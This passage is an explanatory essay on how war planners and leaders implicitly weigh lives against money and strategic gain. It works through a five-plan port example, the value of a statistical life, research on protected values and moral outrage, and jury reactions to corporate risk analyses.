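# Taboo trade-offs in war planning: why leaders do not price lives, and what an AI planner should do without the price

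## What is an exchange rate between lives, money and strategic gain?

War plans differ in how much they cost, how many people die and what they gain. A commander who wants a port can storm it within days and accept heavy losses, or wait for more ships and aircraft, spend several times as much and lose far fewer people. Choosing between those plans means deciding how much money or strategic gain to give up for each death avoided. That amount, which can also be counted in other lives, is an exchange rate.

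Political leaders trade lives against money and strategic gain in every war, but they almost never state the rate. Human staff officers can manage without one, because they can draft a few plans, argue over them and let the leader pick. Comparing plans by calculation is harder without a stated rate, because a calculation that covers both dollars and deaths needs a number, called a weight, to relate them, and leaving deaths out sets that weight at zero.

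AI planners, systems that generate, compare or recommend military plans, now face the same gap. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) reports that in 2025 an AI system at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada had the task of building courses of action, the military term for alternative ways to carry out a mission. Any planner, human or machine, works on behalf of a principal, which in war means a political leader or a commander. If the principal has not said what avoiding a death is worth, the planner must either get that value from somewhere else or find a method that doesn't need it.

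### Five plans for one port

To see what such a weight does, suppose an enemy holds a port. A government's planners have four plans for taking it, A to D, and a fifth, E, that leaves it alone. They estimate each plan's expected deaths, which are the average over the outcomes they think possible, weighted by likelihood. So 400 expected deaths can mean that about 400 people will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance of 4,000 deaths and no deaths otherwise.

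| Plan | Takes the port? | Money | Expected deaths | Total at $2m a death | Total at $10m a death | Total at $30m a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | $2bn | 900 | $3.8bn | $11bn | $29bn |
| B | Yes | $4bn | 400 | $4.8bn | $8bn | $16bn |
| C | Yes | $9bn | 150 | $9.3bn | $10.5bn | $13.5bn |
| D | Yes | $7bn | 450 | $7.9bn | $11.5bn | $20.5bn |
| E | No | $0.5bn | 50 | $0.6bn | $1bn | $2bn |

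The totals add the money to the deaths, at the rate in each heading, and give no credit for the port.

Plan B is better than D at any exchange rate, because it costs $3bn less and 50 fewer people die. None of A, B and C beats another in this way. They form the efficient frontier of the plans that take the port. A plan is on the frontier if no alternative is at least as good on every count and better on at least one.

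Ranking those three takes a weight. Let *w* be the number of dollars that count for as much as one death. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest value of

money + *w* × deaths.

Moving from plan A to plan B costs an extra $2bn and avoids 500 deaths, or $4m per death avoided. Moving from B to C costs another $5bn and avoids 250 deaths, or $20m per death avoided. Plan A is best if avoiding a death is worth less than $4m, B is best between $4m and $20m, and C is best above $20m. A principal who is reluctant to name an exact figure may still be willing to say that it lies between $4m and $20m, which is enough to choose B.

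The same arithmetic can be used to work out the rate that a choice implies. A leader who picks B over both A and C has acted as if avoiding a death were worth between $4m and $20m, even if they never compare money and lives aloud. Economists call such an implied rate a shadow price. Budgets and casualty limits also imply shadow prices. A finance ministry that caps the operation at $5bn rules out plan C, which would have avoided 250 expected deaths at $20m each. A rule that no operation may exceed 500 expected deaths rules out plan A and commits the government to paying at least $4m for each death it avoids. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Sacred versus Pseudo-sacred Values*, argue that shadow pricing is inevitable once the stakes are high, because nobody can spend without limit on every cause they hold sacred.

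Plans A to D all take the port, so its value has not affected the comparison so far. It matters for plan E, which does not take the port. At $10m a death, B comes to $8bn and E to $1bn, so B is the better plan only if the port is worth more than $7bn. The planner therefore needs a second weight, for the strategic gain. B costs $3.5bn more than E and 350 more people die, so the port has to be worth more than $3.5bn plus 350 times *w*. That is $4.9bn if a death counts for $4m and $10.5bn if it counts for $20m. Together, the two weights imply a third rate, between lives and the port, which is harder to say aloud than either of the other two. A principal who counts a death at $10m and the port at $7bn has implicitly agreed that the port is worth 700 lives.

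### The value of a statistical life

Civilian agencies have weighed lives against money for decades. To decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost, government analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. Suppose a safety measure cuts the yearly risk of death by 1 in 500,000 for each of a million people. On average, two fewer people will die that year, though nobody can tell which two. If each of the million would pay $28.40 for that cut, together they would pay $28.4m to prevent two expected deaths, or $14.2m for each.

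The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in the version effective from March 2026, currently values a statistical life at $14.2m for analyses with a base year of 2025. The figure was $9.1m for 2012 and has increased because prices and real incomes have risen.

Much of the evidence behind such numbers comes from wages. *The Military VSL* (Kniesner, Sullivan and Viscusi, 2024) gives the example of a worker choosing between two jobs that are identical except that one is safe and the other kills 1 worker in 100,000 each year. If the worker needs an extra $110 a year to take the dangerous job, the implied value is $110 divided by 1/100,000, or $11m. Real estimates vary a good deal around that. The choices of a rich, cautious person may imply $20m or more, and those of a poor, reckless person $1m or less. An agency's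 figure is a kind of average over studies of many such people.

Using $14.2m in the port example makes B the best option, provided the port is worth about $8.5bn. But the figure measures something narrower than the planner needs. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), says the figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The agency's rules reduce small risks, of at most about 1 in 1,000 a year. A landing that kills 400 of 20,000 soldiers exposes each of them to a risk of 1 in 50. There is no reason to expect that people who want $110 to accept a tiny risk would accept the same rate for one two thousand times larger.

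A deeper difficulty is that a government at war imposes risk on others. The worker in the example weighs their own danger against their own income and can turn the job down. A government that attacks a port risks the lives of soldiers who cannot easily refuse, and of foreign civilians who have no say, for a gain that goes mostly to other people. The amount people would pay to be slightly safer themselves may be relevant to that decision, but it does not settle it.

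The distinction matters less when a state buys body armour or armours a vehicle, which is close to the civilian case because the state is paying to make its own people safer. Kniesner and colleagues have such purchases in mind. They note that the US Department of Defense has no standard value of a statistical life, and they propose $11.8m in 2021 dollars. When they adjust for the pay grades and incomes of the American service members who died in Iraq and Afghanistan, the values run from $3.2m to $27.6m. They recommend using the single figure for most purposes and the range to check how much a result depends on the value chosen. In the port example, a planner using the lowest value would choose plan A, while one using the highest would choose plan C.

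The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the term "value of a statistical life" in 1968. Banzhaf (2014) shows in *Retrospectives* that it grew out of an earlier dispute over pilots' lives in American defence planning.

### Whose deaths are in the total?

The table also weights soldiers and civilians equally, because it adds their deaths into a single number for each plan. Suppose that 100 of the 400 dead under plan B are the government's own soldiers, as are 100 of the 150 under plan C. The extra $5bn for plan C then saves 250 civilians and no soldiers. The break-even rate is still $20m if a civilian death counts as much as a soldier's, but if it counts half as much, C becomes the best plan only when a soldier's death is valued at more than $40m. The weighting can also change the comparison between B and D. If B's 400 dead were all soldiers and D's 450 were all foreign civilians, B would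 no longer be better on every count, and a leader who cared mainly about the army might well pay the extra $3bn for D.

Counting everyone equally is a moral position that needs a defence, even though it looks neutral and many people would defend it. In *The Intractable Normative Complexities of Valuing Foreign Lives*, the legal scholar Masur (2015) argues that even a cosmopolitan government, which values foreign lives as much as domestic ones, would have to decide how enemy combatants compare with allied ones, and how its own soldiers compare with foreign civilians. Its answers might reasonably differ between a war of defence and a war of choice. Masur concludes that any uniform value for foreign lives is almost certain to fail when applied outside the case it was developed for.

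Masur was replying to Rowell and Wexler (2014), whose *Valuing Foreign Lives* proposed, as a default, spending domestic resources according to what the domestic public would pay to protect foreigners. This has the merit of producing a number. In wartime, though, the number would depend on the sympathies of the attacking country's public, and would presumably be lowest for the civilians that public had come to hate.

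### Routine, taboo and tragic trade-offs

This arithmetic, like standard economic theory, measures deaths and dollars on one scale. Most people resist thinking about lives that way, and psychologists who study this resistance classify trade-offs by what is on each side. *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* (Hanselmann and Tanner, 2008) gives everyday examples of three kinds. Comparing two job offers by salary and length of commute is a routine trade-off, between two ordinary goods. The head of a village council who must choose between flood defences and a facelift for the village square faces a taboo trade-off, between people's safety and something ordinarily bought with money. A company that can afford to fix either its dangerous working conditions or its severe pollution, but not both, faces a tragic trade-off, between two things people resist pricing.

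The port example includes every kind of trade-off except the routine kind. Paying $2bn more for plan B to avoid 500 deaths is a taboo trade-off. Choosing between the lives of soldiers and the lives of civilians is a tragic one. Trading lives for the port itself looks taboo if the port is a bargaining chip for later talks, but tragic if it is the only way to get food to a besieged city.

A trade-off is taboo rather than routine when it involves a protected value, which some papers call a sacred value. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) defines a sacred value as one that a moral community treats, openly or tacitly, as having infinite or transcendent importance, so that nobody may compare it with ordinary goods or trade it for them. *Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) starts from the individual and defines protected values as absolute values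 that people resist trading off, particularly against economic ones. It suggests that such values are fundamentally rules about actions, not results. A rule against selling lives, for example, is just as strict for one life as for a thousand. Taken literally, it gives a planner no reason to prefer a plan with 400 deaths to a plan with 450.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) describes a protected value in economic terms as one with an infinite rate of substitution: no amount of another good makes up for losing any of it. Placing infinite weight on deaths would make the port problem simple, but the result would be absurd. The planner would choose E, then discard it for any plan with 49 deaths at any price, and would go on until the treasury was empty. If the principal also placed infinite value on the nation's territory, the calculation would have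 to compare two infinities and would give no answer. Baron and Leshner point out that people cannot in practice spend everything they have on any one thing, and their experiments suggest that many protected values do not hold up when challenged. Tetlock and colleagues caution that a community may declare something infinitely valuable while its members make choices that contradict the declaration. A leader can therefore sincerely believe that life has no price and still make decisions that imply shadow prices for it.

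Another definition helps to explain how both can be true of one person. Fiske and Tetlock (1997), in *Taboo Trade-offs*, apply the term to any explicit comparison or transaction that violates deeply held intuitions about the integrity of certain relationships and the values that rest on them. For example, someone who works out what a friendship is worth in money has already failed as a friend, whatever the answer. Because the comparison must be explicit, a leader who accepts plan B on a general's advice, without setting dollars against deaths, makes no taboo trade-off. The same leader would make one by first valuing a death at $10m and then accepting plan B, even though the money spent and the number of dead would be the same.

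## How do people react to someone who weighs lives against money?

People condemn a decision-maker who weighs a life against money. They condemn long deliberation more than a quick answer, even when the decision-maker ends up saving the life. The main evidence comes from two experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, by Tetlock and colleagues. The researchers expected moral outrage, which combines anger, harsh judgements of character and a wish to punish. They also expected moral cleansing, in which people try to reaffirm the threatened value, for example by volunteering for a good cause. They expected this even from people who had merely thought about the trade.

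### Things that money should not buy

For their first experiment, the researchers recruited 127 undergraduates between 1991 and 1994 from campus political groups that ranged from libertarian to Marxist. The students judged five routine purchases, such as food, a house and a lawyer's services, and nine deals for things Americans do not normally buy and sell, such as body organs, votes and the right to adopt an orphan. One of the nine was paying someone else to do the military service the buyer owed under the draft.

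Outrage averaged 4.48 on a 7-point scale for the taboo deals and 2.68 for the routine ones. Where people drew the line depended partly on their politics. Liberals, conservatives and socialists all objected to the taboo deals. Libertarians hardly did, although the sample included only 12 of them. In their comments, libertarians directed their anger mostly at people they saw as busybodies who invent harms to third parties to justify regulation. Socialists were more offended by routine purchases than the other groups were, and liberals objected to the sale of medical and legal services more than conservatives did.

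The researchers measured moral cleansing by asking the students how willing they were to campaign against a fictitious ballot measure that would legalise the sale of adoption rights. Among those who had just judged the taboo deals, liberals averaged 5.68 and conservatives 5.46 on a 7-point scale, compared with 4.35 and 4.48 among those who were asked before judging the deals. The students may have felt tainted by the deals, or the list of deals may have made the campaign seem more urgent. The researchers accept that their results fit both explanations.

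Fiske and Tetlock trace why some prices cause outrage and others don't to four ways of organising relationships: sharing within a community, deferring to rank, keeping favours even, and trading at a price. A trade-off offends people when it brings prices into a relationship governed by one of the first three. Parents owe care to their children as members of a family, and a conscript owes service to a legitimate authority, so neither duty should be for sale. What people accept can change, however. Americans accepted the hiring of substitute soldiers during the Civil War but no longer did by the First World War.

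### A hospital director, a child and a million dollars

In the other experiment, Tetlock and colleagues gave each of 228 participants one of eight versions of a story about Robert, who directs health care at a large hospital. In half of the versions, Robert could spend $1m on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old, or use the money for things like better equipment and higher salaries to attract good doctors. This is a taboo trade-off because it sets a life against money. In the other half, there was only one liver, and Robert had to choose between Johnny and an equally sick six-year-old, which is a tragic trade-off.

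The researchers also varied whether Robert decided quickly and easily or with great difficulty after much time and thought, and whether he saved Johnny. Combined with the two kinds of trade-off, these variations made the eight versions. Participants rated the decision on scales such as wise to foolish and moral to immoral, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

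| Robert's options | Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a slow, difficult decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnny or $1m | The money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or $1m | Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or another child | The other child | 4.31 | 3.33 |
| Johnny or another child | Johnny | 4.43 | 3.05 |

Participants were more outraged when Robert took a long time to choose between a child's life and money than when he chose quickly (average outrage of 4.48 versus 3.23). When he had to choose between two children, taking a long time instead lowered average outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

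In the money version, long thought increased outrage mainly when Robert made the choice people wanted and saved Johnny. People were outraged when he took the money, whether he decided quickly or slowly. Saving Johnny after a quick decision caused almost no outrage, but saving him after long thought caused about as much as letting one child die, after long thought, to save another. People also rated how much they wanted to punish Robert, for instance by dismissing him or ending a friendship with him. That score was 1.66 when he quickly decided to save Johnny and 3.13 when he took a long time, close to the 3.35 when he took the money at once.

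Tetlock and colleagues explain this in the same way as the earlier example of pricing a friendship. They argue that making the comparison is already a failure of duty, and that the failure grows the longer someone thinks. A simpler explanation is that hesitation is evidence about character. If Robert needed a long time to prefer Johnny to the money, he presumably came close to choosing the money, and he might choose it next time. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also cannot separate the effect of slowness from the effect of difficulty, because the slow decisions were always the difficult ones.

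On either explanation, anyone who openly weighs lives against money risks outrage. Suppose a defence minister in the port example orders a study of whether plan C, which costs $20m for each extra death it avoids, is worth the money, and chooses C after thinking it over. Of the plans that take the port, C leads to the fewest deaths, but the study is written proof that the minister considered refusing to pay for it. In Robert's story, having considered refusing was enough to more than double the outrage.

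### Why the taboo choice feels easy

Hanselmann and Tanner put participants in the position of the decision-maker, whereas those in the hospital experiment judged somebody else. They used the village council, the criticised company and the job offers described earlier. In their first experiment, 84 students at the University of Zurich rated how hard each decision was from 1 to 7. The taboo choices averaged 2.34, the routine choice 2.89 and the tragic choices 5.25. A second experiment, with 130 students and a better measure of difficulty, gave the same order, with averages of 3.11 for taboo, 3.77 for routine and 4.64 for tragic choices.

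The taboo choices were easy but not pleasant. In the first experiment, students reported slightly more negative feelings about them than about the routine choice (3.28 against 2.90), but in the second the difference was too small to be reliable. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) used 22 scenarios to separate truly taboo choices from those that are only difficult or confusing. It also found that people dislike taboo choices but find them easy to judge.

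Hanselmann and Tanner suggest that a protected value works as a shortcut. Once a person sees that safety is at stake on one side and only money on the other, they can decide for that reason alone, without weighing the two. This fits the hospital results, where observers approve of the people who find a taboo choice easy.

But the scenarios may exaggerate the effect. In the village case, nearly everyone chose the flood defences over the facelift, with an average answer of 1.26 on a scale where 1 meant clearly in favour of the defences. Almost any choice is easy when one option is so much better. A fairer test would offer something valuable in exchange for a small amount of safety, as war plans often do. Paying $5bn more for plan C to avoid 250 deaths is also a taboo trade-off, and people might not find it easy.

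If the shortcut is real, it also helps explain why people who hold a protected value so often cannot say at what rate they would trade it for something else, because they have always been able to decide without working out a rate.

### Are protected values rules about acts?

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca propose that protected values are rules about actions rather than results. If so, people who hold such values should be insensitive to quantity, so that destroying a large forest seems no worse to them than destroying a small one. They should also care more about what they do themselves than about what happens. Baron and Leshner mention people who say it is wrong to buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would change nothing. And when a trade-off is unavoidable, people with protected values should become angry and persuade themselves that it doesn't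 exist. In five studies, Baron and Spranca found that each of these tendencies went together with refusing to trade.

The last tendency may be the most familiar in government. A leader who will not choose between a cheap plan and one with fewer deaths can send the staff away to find a plan with both advantages. Baron and Leshner found something similar when they asked people about conflicts between two protected values. People resolved these conflicts much as they resolved others, but tended to feel that such conflicts did not occur in reality.

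A rule about actions should also make people more reluctant to cause harm than to allow it. Preferring a harmful failure to act over an action that does equal or less harm is called omission bias. In three experiments, Ritov and Baron found that this bias was stronger in people with protected values (*Protected values and omission bias*, 1999). In one of their scenarios, a convoy is taking food to refugees in a famine. Redirecting it to a larger camp would save 1,000 people, but 100 people would die in the camp that was expecting it. Someone who only counts deaths would redirect the convoy, while someone with a strict rule against causing deaths would not, even though 900 more people would die as a result.

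Ritov and Baron also found, in one experiment, that some people are more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to make a gain. In war, almost any operation can be described either way. For example, a government that never held the port in Plan B could describe taking it as a gain, while a government that held it last year could describe the same operation as preventing a loss.

Later experiments contradict parts of this account. Tanner and Medin's contrary result is the title of their 2004 paper, *Protected values: No omission bias and no framing effects*. Bartels and Medin showed that insensitivity to quantity can depend on how the experimenter asks the question (*Are Morally-Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of their Choices?*, 2007).

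They gave 74 undergraduates the convoy scenario and two environmental ones. Half of the students used Ritov and Baron's format, in which they said whether they would act and then gave the largest amount of harm at which they would still do so. A student who would redirect the convoy if doing so killed at most 300 people scores 300 divided by 1,000, or 0.3. The rest used a format based on work by Connolly and Reb, in which they answered yes or no at a series of levels of harm. For the convoy, the levels were 100, 300, 500, 700 and 900 deaths. The score is the highest level at which the student says yes. In both formats, a higher score means that the student pays more attention to the totals.

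The first format replicated the earlier finding. Students with more protected values on the three issues had lower scores (a correlation of −0.57). In the other format, students with more protected values had higher scores (a correlation of 0.38). Bartels and Medin think the open question draws attention to whether one may cause any harm at all, while the series of questions assumes that some trade is acceptable and draws attention to how many can be saved. They compare this to the owner of an heirloom, who may refuse to sell it at any price but, after deciding to sell, may insist on the best price out of respect for the same object.

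This result calls for caution because each format had only about 37 students. On the convoy scenario, the only one about human lives, the differences were not statistically reliable in either format because so many students held a protected value about causing deaths by starvation. Baron has also objected that a student who says yes at every level may prefer acting to not acting, whatever the numbers. Still, the reversal is hard to reconcile with the idea that protected values are fixed rules that apply regardless of results. It also means that a leader's refusal to trade lives at all is weak evidence of how that leader would respond to a list of specific numbers.

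Baron and Leshner tested how absolutely people hold protected values by making the harm smaller or less likely. In one experiment, 49 people acted as regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included a fatal allergic reaction in one in a million people who ate it, and the benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. Participants first said whether they would approve the wheat at various probabilities of harm and benefit. They then chose among statements of principle, such as that the wheat would be acceptable only if there were no harm.

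In the cases where people endorsed such an absolute statement, they had still approved the wheat 43% of the time when the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was 1 in 10,000,000. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10, they approved it only 7.5% of the time. For people without a protected value, the figures were 85.5% and 33.7%. A follow-up with 52 people varied the number of harmful events as well as their probability. People with protected values responded to both about as much as people without them did. Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held".

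The conclusion is too strong for war planning. People set aside protected values mostly when the harm was very unlikely, and many may treat a 1 in 10,000,000 chance as zero. A landing will almost certainly kill hundreds. At that end of the scale, approval was 7.5%, which looks fairly close to a refusal. Argument had less effect than changing the odds. In another experiment, Baron and Leshner asked 50 students to think of benefits that would justify breaking a protected value, and the students changed their minds about only 10% of the values they had called absolute.

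These results suggest that a protected value is more like a strong starting position than an infinite weight, since people hold to it or give way depending on the question. This is compatible with the outrage findings, because people can respond flexibly to numbers in a questionnaire and still resent an official who brings numbers up.

### Describing the same choice differently

If outrage depends on how people see a trade-off, a decision-maker can reduce it by describing the trade-off differently. Suppose a minister rejects plan C and says that avoiding 250 deaths is not worth $5bn. That is a taboo trade-off, because it weighs lives against money. The minister could instead say that the $5bn will buy armoured vehicles that save 400 soldiers in the next campaign. That makes the trade-off tragic, because it weighs lives against lives. Or the minister could make the decision sound routine by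 leaving out the deaths and calling plan B the best use of the defence budget. In *Thinking the unthinkable*, Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept violations of protected values when they are presented in one of these ways.

The clearest number comes from Tetlock's experiment on markets in human organs, described in *Attending to Moral Values* by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues. Tetlock told firm opponents of such markets that sales would be legal only where they saved lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor people would get financial help to buy organs, and that the rules would stop them from selling their own out of desperation. Of the participants who had treated the question as one of protected values, 40% changed their minds.

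That is a large shift, although 60% of participants did not change their view. It also overstates the effect of wording alone. Help for the poor and a ban on desperate sales change the policy itself, so a person could reasonably reject the old policy and accept the new one. The participants also heard everything at once, so nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the lives saved.

McGraw and Tetlock (2005), in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*, tested descriptions more directly in four studies using short scenarios. One study compared three offers a roommate might make: open payment, an even exchange, and disguised payment. In a commentary, *The Price of Friendship*, Johar (2005) points out that participants found open payment more confusing than the other offers, yet were as willing to accept it as the even exchange. They were more willing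 to accept the disguised payment than either of these. What people call improper therefore differs from what they will accept, at least when the stakes are as low as a favour between roommates.

Another of the four studies concerned a breach of social norms by President Clinton. The researchers gave participants a justification that presented the breach as an even exchange. It did not reduce the anger of people who already disliked Clinton, or their wish to punish him. As Johar notes, the study can't show whether they ignored the justification, disbelieved it or thought it insufficient. The reason hardly matters for a wartime leader, because the leader's opponents are the people most likely to object to a trade of lives for money and the least likely to be persuaded by a better description of it.

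People's reactions also depend on what they have just seen. Iliev and colleagues report an experiment with nine dilemmas in which someone could do harm to prevent a greater harm, such as a hostage who can save others by killing one of them. Some versions described the killing vividly, some used neutral language, and some greatly increased the number of people saved. Participants who read the vivid versions first became more willing to do harm in later dilemmas. Those who began with the large numbers became less willing, presumably because saving a few people seemed a weaker reason to do harm after they had considered saving many. If briefings work the same way, presenting a gruesome plan first would make leaders more willing to approve the next one.

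Descriptions can also have the opposite effect. *The Cost of Conviction* (2026), the abstract of a conference talk, summarises studies in which people became less willing to compromise, more vulnerable to outrage and readier to act when an issue was presented in terms of sacred values rather than consequences. The abstract gives no figures. If the finding holds, a minister who has presented plan B as a matter of budgets has to expect a rival to present it as a price on soldiers' lives.

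### From students to heads of government

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, with some internet volunteers, and they responded to invented cases. Their answers bear both on how the public reacts to a leader who weighs lives against money in war and on how the leader reacts to having to do it.

The hospital experiment is reasonable evidence on the first question, since a voter who reads about a minister's decision is in much the same position as a participant who reads about Robert's. But voters also know a leader's party, record and stated reasons, whereas the participants knew almost nothing else about Robert. Johar argues that people who see surprising behaviour in real life look for a motive, and that the motive they find can change their reaction. Johar adds that a short scenario makes one social norm stand out, so participants may say what they think they should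 do rather than what they would do. Many of McGraw and Tetlock's participants said that a man should not sell a pen at any price if the offer broke the norms of a relationship, but Johar notes that people regularly sell objects of sentimental value on eBay.

The evidence on the second question is much thinner. A student who imagines running a village council has no budget, no advisers and no earlier decisions to defend. Heads of government may find taboo trade-offs easier than students do because they have made so many of them, or harder because the deaths will be real. Laboratory work can't settle this because, as Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) point out in *The price of your soul*, experimenters usually cannot carry out what participants decide about sacred values. The studies also don't show whether leaders reason in private as they speak in public. Johar suggests comparing public with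 private exchanges, reasoning that people who follow a norm for the sake of their image should follow it less closely when nobody is watching.

The stakes also differ. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic acknowledge that most of this research concerns low-stakes settings, and they expect people to defer less to sacred values when honouring them means giving up more. Johnny had a name and an age and was certain to die without the operation, whereas nobody knows who the 400 expected to die under plan B will be until the landing begins, which may make their lives easier to trade. A government at war can also usually claim that the nation's safety is at stake, which puts a protected value on both sides of the trade-off from the start.

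So the hospital result probably carries over to war, though the effect may be larger or smaller. Reactions will also vary from person to person. The libertarians in the first experiment saw little wrong with prices that appalled other students, and defence economists may be similar. An analyst who feels no outrage at a figure for dollars per death will find it hard to predict how much outrage it will cause when the minister has to defend it.

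## Why do political leaders leave the exchange rate unstated?

Fear of that outrage is the most obvious reason for leaders to leave the exchange rate unstated, and the one with the most evidence. Leaders may also share the taboo and avoid the thought even in private. They may want to keep the rate from an enemy or a court. They may also depend on colleagues who would back a plan but would never agree on the price of a life it implies.

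Several of these reasons can apply in one government, but they don't all imply that the leader has a rate in mind. A leader who fears voters may be hiding one, while a leader who avoids thinking about the trade-off does not have one.

### How voters treat politicians who explain a trade-off

Tetlock has long described people as intuitive politicians, who choose partly by considering how they would justify the choice to anyone able to punish them. Fiske and Tetlock apply this to officials who cannot escape taboo trade-offs because money is short and the job requires a decision. Such officials blur the trade-off, pass it to someone else or delay it. A defence minister choosing between plans for the port could report the money and the deaths in separate chapters, appoint a commission, or ask for one more estimate. Fiske and Tetlock think that honest reasoning that makes the trade-off plain is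 likely to be the least effective strategy for the official's career and even for social peace.

Tetlock tested part of this with politicians' arguments about abortion, and the economist Bryan Caplan quotes the results in the blog post *Tetlock and Taboo*. Tetlock sorted students into pro-choice, pro-life and ambivalent groups and presented them with politicians who justified their positions in different ways. Some politicians denied that there was any trade-off. Some admitted one and said they were unsure of the right answer. Others said both sides had legitimate feelings and gave philosophical reasons for leaning one way. The more complex the reasoning, the less a politician's own side trusted and respected them. The other side gave them little credit for complex reasoning and, if anything, thought slightly worse of them. Only deeply ambivalent students preferred the complex version.

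This seems to conflict with the hospital experiment, in which long thought about two sick children made people less angry. The difference may be that everyone could see that both children had a claim. People committed to one side of the abortion debate often don't accept that the other side has one, so a politician who agonises seems to be conceding. If that is right, openness hurts a leader most when supporters think only one consideration should count, as when a minister weighs soldiers' lives against money.

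Some voters admire a leader who faces hard choices, but they may need to be reminded of that ideal. *Constraints* (2011), a blog summary of a chapter by Tetlock, describes an experiment in which some participants were first prompted to think of a "thoughtful statesman". Only they favoured speeches that acknowledged trade-offs. Participants who got a neutral prompt disliked such speeches about as much as those who got a prompt against compromise. A leader who plans to speak openly about trade-offs would therefore have to bring the thoughtful statesman to voters' minds, while rivals encourage them to see an opportunist who bends to win votes.

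Critics can work out a price from a leader's decision even if the leader never states one. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic expect these shadow prices to set off political blame games. If the minister picks plan B over plan C, an opposition politician can divide plan C's extra $5bn cost by the 250 more lives it was expected to save, and announce that the government refused to pay $20m to save a life. A minister who never stated a rate can answer that the casualty estimates were unreliable or that plan C would have failed. One who had valued a death at $10m would find it hard to deny refusing because of the cost. Leaving the rate unstated therefore protects the leader mainly by leaving room to argue about whether there was a trade-off.

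### A written price in court

A company that prices lives can be punished if the number is discovered after an accident. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8bn in punitive damages after passengers in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu were severely burned. According to the economist Viscusi, in *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the award arose partly because the company had compared the risks of such fires with the cost of changing the design.

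Viscusi tested whether the analysis itself provokes jurors by asking almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident. Different versions of the case varied whether the company had analysed the risk beforehand and what kind of analysis it had done. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had systematically weighed risk against cost, and even a sound analysis did not make such awards less likely. The penalty was larger when the company had followed government practice and used a higher value of life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which jurors choosing the size of an award start from whatever large number they have just seen.

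This creates a perverse incentive. Suppose a design change costs $400m and would prevent 40 deaths, or $10m per death prevented. A company that values a death at $3m rejects the change, and so does one that values it at $9m. The second company puts more weight on its customers' safety, yet the experiment suggests that a jury would fine it more. A company that did no calculation could expect the lightest punishment.

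Jurors may have been punishing companies for knowingly disregarding a danger, which is what punitive damages are meant for, rather than for pricing lives. A company with a risk analysis knew that people would probably die and went ahead, while a company without one can plead ignorance. This could explain the effect of having an analysis, but not why a higher value of life raised the penalty. Jurors may also have been influenced by real cases they remembered. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the uproar over the Ford Pinto, because Ford had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to the car.

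Later work supports the main finding but qualifies it. Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, again found that mock jurors punish companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the trial presented the analysis. In a second experiment, mock jurors were unable or unwilling to follow instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards. Vidmar, in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, argues that a book based on this line of work contains errors and overreaches. The first experiment also has an obvious weakness, because each person answered a short scenario alone, while real jurors hear both sides and argue with each other.

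Companies do seem to have drawn the lesson. General Motors recalled cars in 2014 over a faulty ignition switch, and Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, attributes the company's failure to think systematically about safety to the courts' hostility towards risk analyses. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since a car maker can neglect safety for many other reasons. If it is right, the courts' hostility can lead a company to stop analysing risks, which is worse than concealing the analysis. Viscusi proposes that companies value lives more highly than they have, at around the $9.1m then used in transport policy, and that the law protect their analyses.

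American leaders have less to fear from a civil jury than General Motors had, because the law largely bars soldiers' families from suing the government over deaths in combat. But civilian deaths raise the question of war crimes. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, but it has no formula for "excessive". A commander who has written nothing down can defend a strike as a reasonable judgement in the circumstances. If the file records that the port was worth 700 civilian lives, a prosecutor can argue that 700 was far too many, or that a particular strike broke the commander's own limit.

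That is a reason not to write the number down, but it is unclear how much weight commanders give it. A written number can also help the defence prove that somebody weighed the harm before attacking. Armed forces have written down limits on expected civilian deaths, known as casualty cut-off values, so fear of the law does not always stop them.

### What openness cost a civilian agency

American regulators have stated a price, the value of a statistical life, for decades, so stating one does not always bring ruin. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) notes that the measure has always been controversial, and one of the best-known disputes came in 2003.

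That year officials in the Bush administration attached an alternative calculation to two environmental studies, one on Clear Skies, a plan to change air pollution rules, and one on snowmobiles. *E.P.A. Drops Age-Based Cost Studies* (Seelye and Tierney, 2003) reported that the alternative valued the life of a person under 70 at $3.7m and the life of an older person at $2.3m, instead of counting all lives equally. Critics called it the "senior death discount". Carol Browner, who had run the EPA under President Clinton, said that the approach, together with other conservative assumptions, would cut the estimated benefits of one air pollution rule from $77bn to $8bn.

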